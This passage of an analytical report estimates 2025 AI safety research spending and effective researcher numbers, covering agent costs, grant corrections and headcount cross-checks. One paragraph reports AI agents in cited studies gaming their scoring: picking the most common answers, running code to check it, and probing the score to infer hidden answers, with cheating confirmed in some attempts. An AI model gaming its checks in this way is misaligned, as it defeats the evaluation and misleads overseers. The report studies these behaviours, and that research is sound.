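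**$18,000 / 800 hours = $22.50 per agent-hour**

At that rate, a 2,000-hour working year costs $45,000, about the same as the PhD stipend in the earlier examples. Running an agent continuously would cost $197,000 a year, close to a nonprofit salary.

The saving on this project was smaller than the hourly rate suggests. If the two people worked eight hours a day, they worked 112 hours in total. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, their time would have cost $16,800, almost as much as the agents did. At Anthropic's average staff cost, it would have been about $72,000. The agents got a far better result, but they could invent new methods and submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked, while the two people were tuning old methods.

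Chen and colleagues give a much lower figure for their agents in August, about $4 an hour. That covers only the cost of running the AI model and leaves out the GPU it used for experiments, so we can't conclude that the price had fallen by four fifths since April. If each agent kept an H200 rented the whole time at $5.40 an hour, the total would be $9.40 an hour.

Their broader comparison with people covered seven of the ten kinds of failure they studied. For these, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed methods, with up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents at $9.40 an hour each would cost about $300 per failure over that time. At $150 an hour, the researchers would have cost at most $33,600, or $4,800 per failure, so the agents were about 16 times cheaper on this measure. Dividing $150 by $4 would give a ratio of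 37 instead.

But the people had one attempt, with no chance to see results and improve. The agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of its lead may be luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

### What the hourly cost leaves out

People still had to choose the problem, build the scoring and check the results, and neither the $18,000 nor the $4 an hour includes that work.

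Building the scoring took a lot of work in both studies. Wen and colleagues had to remove patterns that would have let the agents score well without solving the problem, and the agents found more. On a maths test, the most common answer was often correct, so an agent could choose it without using the weak model. On a coding test, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. Chen and colleagues used an automated monitor to look for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which produced a method they reported.

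Suppose five people, each costing $300,000 a year, spend three months building and checking a test like the one in April. Their time costs $375,000. With one $18,000 run, the project costs $393,000, or $491 per agent-hour. If they can use the test for 20 runs without further work, the cost falls to $46 per agent-hour. The low hourly rates are realistic only for problems where people have already built a good test and can keep using it.

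The result also has to be useful in other settings. Import AI (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in maths but only 47% in coding, though the coding figure was still double the human result. A different method failed to transfer to Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers suspect that they set it up badly.

#### Research without an automatic score

A lot of safety research has no score to improve. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on this kind of work by giving them the main research questions of two unpublished papers. One paper, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when new data differs from the data a model expects. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on its AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, plus GPU credits. Researchers who wrote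 the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken GPU systems, but their judgement was weak. They dropped good ideas after small, unconvincing tests, and when automated reviewers criticised the work, they added caveats instead of starting again. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five hours.

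Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that extra time or money would have changed the outcome much. A different agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, spent its whole budget in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes. There were only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI system had written the submissions, so this is early evidence. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some.

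These failures were obvious to experts, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents could also produce convincing safety research with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company might then release a dangerous model because it wrongly believed the model was safe. The harm could far outweigh any saving on research, and it wouldn't appear in a spending total.

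### Converting agent-hours into researcher-years

The $18,000 from April can give at least three different numbers of researcher-years:

- Dividing the money by a $200,000 salary gives 0.09.
- Dividing the 800 agent-hours by a 2,000-hour year gives 0.4.
- Counting the two people's 112 hours gives 0.06.

The last figure is a minimum estimate of what people would have needed to match the agents, since two people didn't get close in a week. None of the three figures is a good general conversion rate, because all come from one problem with an unusually clear score. Applying any of them to the projects in the July study would credit the agents with research they failed to do.

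For now, it is best to count only people as researchers and leave spending on agents in the compute line. This also avoids counting the agents' work twice, since Anthropic's 6% safety share of research compute presumably already includes the safety work its agents do.

An estimator who wants to include the agents' contribution can ask how much of the researchers' own work they take over. If agents can do a share *a* of the work, and setting up and checking that share takes people a fraction *c* of the time they would have needed to do it themselves, then

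**output per researcher = 1 / (1 − a + a × c)**

This assumes that people use the time they save to do equally useful research. The shares below are invented, because none of the three studies measured them.

| Share agents can do | Human time still needed for that share | Output per researcher | A team of 20 does the work of |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 25% | 1.08 | 22 |
| 30% | 25% | 1.29 | 26 |
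| 60% | 25% | 1.82 | 36 |
| 30% | 75% | 1.08 | 22 |
| 30% | 120% | 0.94 | 19 |

In the last row, the team would be better off without the agents, because checking the agents' work takes longer than it would have taken the team to do it. This could happen in research where errors are hard to spot.

The total also has to include the agents' cost. In the second row, agents replace 30% of the work of 20 people, or 12,000 hours a year. If one agent-hour replaces one human hour, that costs $270,000 at the April rate, a small addition to $6 million of staff costs. If replacing one human hour takes seven agent-hours, roughly the ratio of the agents' 800 hours to the two people's 112, the cost is $1.9 million.

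A funder should also find out who will check the results. If a laboratory's five researchers already spend all their time checking agents' work, another $500,000 for agents will produce more unchecked results, while the same money could pay for a sixth researcher.

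## Putting the corrections together in one estimate

2025 is the latest year that allows a full estimate, because most of the 2026 total is planned spending. The estimate below covers technical research on preventing serious harm from advanced AI and leaves out governance research, training programmes and product safeguards. It groups spending by who does the work, not by who pays.

The nonprofit and university rows start from the $513 million that philanthropic funders committed. The university row is an assumed 10% of that, or $51 million, plus $10 million of public research grants, because the funders' totals don't show how much went to universities. The remaining $462 million goes to nonprofits and independent researchers. The $100 million for government institutes is a placeholder for their combined budgets. The companies don't report their total safety spending, so their figure comes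 from estimates of staff and compute.

| 2025, $ million unless stated | Nonprofits | Universities | Government institutes | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reported dollars | 462 | 61 | 100 | none (1,180 built up) |
| After timing and double counting | 379 | 50 | 75 | 1,180 |
| Spent on research | 152 | 40 | 38 | 1,180 |
| Compute, travel and events | 38 | 6 | 9 | 900 |
| Left for researchers | 114 | 34 | 28 | 280 |
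| Overhead per researcher, $ | 70,000 | 9,000 | 40,000 | 140,000 |
| Fully loaded cost per researcher, $ | 300,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 1.25 million |
| Effective researchers | 380 | 340 | 140 | 220 |

The total is about 1,080 effective researchers, counting university researchers as PhD students or postdocs and those in the other three rows as experienced staff.

The timing correction keeps 82% of grant money, the ratio of $422 million to $513 million found earlier. The 75% figure for government institutes excludes money they pass on to other researchers. The 40% research share for nonprofits is slightly below the 45% of Coefficient Giving's portfolio that went to technical safety, because some technical grantees also run events and shared offices.

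Overhead has its own row but is already part of the fully loaded cost, so subtracting it from spending as well would count it twice. For nonprofits, that mistake would remove $27 million from the $114 million and lower the estimate from 380 researchers to 290.

### Building the company figure

The best recent count of company safety staff comes from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of a Bloomberg column from March 2026, it found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and deliberately counted broadly, including temporary fellows, people who hunt for bugs in return for rewards, and staff who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental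 health.

Some of that work is out of scope, so the estimate counts 60% of the 373, or about 224 people. The 60% is a guess. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told the columnist that the count was too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said that 119, its share of the total, "materially understates" its safety staff. But the count dates from early 2026, and the teams were probably smaller on average during 2025.

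The estimate also needs a 2025 figure for the cost of each employee. Hale reports that Anthropic spent $489 million on staff in the third quarter of 2025, or $1.96 billion at an annual rate. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK. If it grew by the same percentage every month, it had roughly 1,740 employees in mid-August 2025 and spent $1.12 million a year on each. If it added the same number of people every month, it had about 2,500 and spent $780,000 on each. Adding $140,000 per employee for office space and support gives about $1.25 million for the central estimate and $0.9 million for the low one.

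The high value must include the restricted stock that Anthropic's accounts left out. NDTV Profit reports that the company would have recorded $2.9 billion for this stock if the share sale had taken place at the end of June 2026. If half of that paid for work in 2025, it adds about $0.9 million per person, raising the cost per person to $2.2 million. Applying one company's pay to all four also weakens the estimate, particularly because OpenAI's stock awards seem to be larger.

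For compute, the earlier method gives $272 million at Anthropic. OpenAI's research compute was about half of its $16 billion cloud bill, so if safety took 4% of it, that adds $320 million. The same $320 million is used for Google DeepMind and xAI combined, because there is no better figure, and the total rounds to $900 million. If safety's share was 4% at Anthropic and 2% at the others, the total is about $500 million. With shares of 8% and 10%, it is about $2 billion.

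The company row's total of about $280 million comes from multiplying 220 researchers by $1.25 million each. The row shows what those researchers cost, but it isn't independent evidence of how many there are.

### Carrying the ranges through

In each cell below, the first value gives the fewest researchers, the second is the central value and the third gives the most.

| Input | Nonprofits | Universities | Government institutes |
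|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reported dollars, $ million | 410 / 462 / 487 | 36 / 61 / 113 | 60 / 100 / 150 |
| Kept after timing and double counting | 70 / 82 / 95% | 70 / 82 / 95% | 65 / 75 / 90% |
| Spent on research | 25 / 40 / 55% | 65 / 80 / 95% | 30 / 50 / 70% |
| Kept after compute, travel and events | 60 / 75 / 85% | 75 / 85 / 95% | 60 / 75 / 85% |
| Fully loaded cost, $ thousand | 400 / 300 / 220 | 130 / 100 / 80 | 270 / 200 / 160 |

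The range for fully loaded cost includes uncertainty about overhead. For companies, the inputs are 250, 373 or 750 safety staff, with 35%, 60% or 80% of their work in scope.

Setting every input to its worst value at once gives a very wide range. For nonprofits, the five low values reduce the result by factors of 1.13, 1.17, 1.60, 1.25 and 1.33. Multiplied together, these reduce it 3.5-fold, from 380 to 110. But independent errors would rarely all point the same way. In that case, a better combined factor is:

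**combined factor = exp(√(sum of the squared logarithms of the factors))**

For nonprofits this gives 1.87 instead of 3.5, and a low estimate of 200.

| | Central | Independent errors | All extremes together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nonprofits | 380 | 200–620 | 110–980 |
| Universities | 340 | 180–690 | 90–1,210 |
| Government institutes | 140 | 60–260 | 30–500 |
| Frontier AI companies | 220 | 110–480 | 90–600 |
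| Total | 1,080 | 800–1,600 | 320–3,300 |

The range of 800–1,600 is probably somewhat too narrow, because some errors affect more than one figure. For example, if grants pay out more slowly than assumed, both the nonprofit and university figures are too high. The 320–3,300 range is too wide even as a worst case, because its upper end counts some grant money twice, under both nonprofits and universities.

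#### Dollars and researchers rank the rows differently

Companies account for $1,180 million of research spending, or 84% of the total. Nonprofits account for $152 million, and universities and government institutes for about $40 million each. Nonprofits have the largest share of effective researchers. Universities are second with 31%, though they have 3% of the money, and companies have about a fifth.

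If we treat the staff and compute errors as independent, the companies spend roughly $0.75–2.4 billion, and even the low end is well above all other spending combined. The ranking by number of researchers is much less certain. If a PhD student or postdoc does half as much useful research as an experienced researcher, the university figure falls to 170 and the companies move into second place. They would move into first place if a company researcher did more than 1.7 times as much useful research as a nonprofit researcher.

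#### Which input matters most

Each row of the next table changes one input and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input changed | Range tested | Total effective researchers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Universities' share of philanthropic grants | 5–20% | 960–1,330 |
| Company safety staff | 250–750 | 1,010–1,310 |
| Nonprofits' research share | 25–55% | 940–1,230 |
| Nonprofits' cost per researcher | $400,000–220,000 | 990–1,220 |
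| Share of grants kept after timing | 70–95% | 980–1,200 |

Uncertainty about how the money is split between nonprofits and universities widens the range of the total most. Under the central assumptions, $1 million in grants supports 5.6 researchers at universities and 0.8 at nonprofits. Much of that gap comes from the lower pay of students and postdocs, and some from nonprofits' spending on other things. This uncertainty is also the easiest to reduce, since someone could label the recipients of the few hundred largest grants in a week or two.

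Company compute is the most important input to the dollar total. Raising the estimate from $500 million to $2 billion adds $1.5 billion without changing the number of researchers.

### Checking against a count of people

McAleese, whose grant totals appear earlier, also counted people in 2025. He found 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then guessed the number of FTEs at each from its website, LinkedIn page and research output. His totals were about 620 in technical safety at organisations that were still active and about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, or roughly 1,100 altogether.

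The estimate of 1,100 covers only technical research, so it should be compared with the 620. Its closeness to the 1,080 above is a coincidence. Sorting his technical list by type of employer shows where the 1,100 and the 620 differ.

| Technical researchers | Estimate from dollars | McAleese's list |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nonprofits and independents | 380 | 280 |
| Universities | 340 | 130 |
| Government institutes | 140 | 50 |
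| Frontier AI companies | 220 | 90 |
| Start-ups | not included | 70 |
| Total | 1,080 | 620 |

The list almost certainly misses people. It has ten FTEs at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), but a researcher there put the number at about 18. It omits many Chinese groups, as well as academics who do relevant work without calling it AI safety. It has 40 people at Anthropic, a third of Glass.ai's 119, because McAleese looked for teams working full time on technical safety, while Glass.ai counted much more broadly.

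A few errors inflate the count instead. One version of the list includes the nonprofit Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. On the non-technical list, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence has 25 FTEs, but someone there thought that perhaps a quarter of them were relevant to advanced AI.

McAleese's new figures for past years are well above his old ones, but this is weak evidence that his current count is too low. He had changed his method and now assumed that each organisation had always been its current size. For instance, he counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from 2010 onwards, far more than AI Impacts counted there in 2016. One reader inferred from the revisions that the true current number might be 50–100% higher than McAleese's count, which would put technical safety at 930–1,240 FTEs, in line with the dollar estimate. The change of method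 also means that the list shouldn't be used to calculate cost per person in earlier years.

The number of technical researchers in 2025 was probably between 620 and 1,080. The lower figure leaves out some researchers, while the higher one may include grants that new groups hadn't yet used to hire people.

#### What the cost per person reveals

Dividing spending by headcount is a quick way to find mistakes in either figure.

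| Spending and headcount | $ per person | Problem |
|---|---:|---|
| McAleese's 2024 grants, $100 million, over 1,100 people | 91,000 | Counts company and government staff but not their pay |
| Philanthropic commitments for 2025, $513 million, over 1,100 | 466,000 | Same |
| Manifund's expected total for 2026, $1,852 million, over 1,100 | 1.7 million | Includes plans and unpaid pledges |
| Nonprofit grants after timing, $379 million, over 600 | 630,000 | Includes training, events and other non-research grants |
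| Company staff and compute, $1,180 million, over 90 | 13 million | Misses many staff, or overstates compute |

At $91,000 per person, the estimate is far too low for a field where many people work at nonprofits and companies. It suggests that somebody else is paying part of the cost, or that the headcount treats part-timers and volunteers as full-time staff. The $466,000 estimate has the same mismatch between grants and headcount, but it is more likely to mislead because the larger grant total makes it look reasonable.

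The nonprofit row uses the roughly 600 people at nonprofits on McAleese's technical and non-technical lists combined. At the earlier figure of $400,000 each, including compute and events, they would cost $240 million, which leaves about $140 million unexplained. Missing staff and slow payments could account for some of it. So could research fellowships, short training programmes whose participants don't appear on staff lists. If 1,500 fellows each spent three months on a programme that cost $20,000 per person, they would account for $30 million and 375 person-years.

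For companies, even with the central estimate of 224 people, each person would use $4 million of compute a year. That is high enough to suggest that the central compute figure is too large or that the companies are right about the missing staff.

### What the next $1 million buys

None of these averages shows what an extra $1 million would buy. The invented nonprofit from the overhead section spends $400,000 per researcher, so on average $1 million pays for 2.5 researchers. If it has ten researchers and receives another $1 million, the result in the first year depends on what limits its work.

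| Situation | Use of the $1 million | Extra researcher-years in the first year |
|---|---|---:|
| Good applicants waiting, spare desks and support staff | Three hires at $330,000 each | 3.0 |
| Same, but each hire takes six months | Three hires for half a year | 1.5 |
| Needs a new team leader first | Leader after six months, 1.7 other hires after nine | 0.9 |
| Staff lose a fifth of their time waiting for GPUs | Compute, with no hires | 2.0 |
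| No suitable candidates | Unspent | 0 |

In the best case, the extra money achieves more per dollar than average because the laboratory has already paid for its office and administration. In the GPU case, the laboratory gains the equivalent of two researchers without hiring anyone, as long as the time its researchers spent waiting for GPUs was wasted. A second $1 million for compute would achieve much less because the shortage would be gone.

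The limits differ between types of employer. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many also admit fewer people than they have room for. This suggests that they lack supervisors, or applicants they consider good enough, more than they lack money for places.

Universities may have plenty of willing students but lose the professors who would supervise them. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) gives median salaries of $80,000–124,000 for US professors of philosophy, political science and economics, and reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Those fields aren't technical safety, but a machine learning professor probably has an even better outside offer. A university that loses a professor can't replace that supervision by accepting more student grants.

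Money rarely limits safety research at a frontier company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so an outside donor's $1 million would change very little there. The amount of safety research the company does depends on how its managers divide researchers and chips between safety and other work.

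A funder can learn most of this by asking an applicant whom it would hire, when they could start, who would supervise them and how long experiments wait for chips. These answers are far more useful for a grant decision than any average in the tables above.

### What to publish with the figure

Anyone who publishes a spending total or a researcher count should state the following, with the answers for this estimate in brackets:

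- The year, and the date of any input from another year (2025, with company staff counted in early 2026).
- The scope (technical research only, without governance, training or product safeguards).
- The basis (payment basis for grants, assuming that Coefficient's awards last two years).
- The performers included, and how regranting was removed (four types of organisation, without start-ups).
- The treatment of equity (cost recorded in the accounts, with unrecorded restricted stock only in the high estimate).
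- The treatment of overhead (included in the cost per researcher, without costs that universities absorb).
- The treatment of gifts in kind (no separate value added for donated compute, model access or staff time).
- The range, and how the errors were combined (800–1,600 effective researchers, assuming independent errors).
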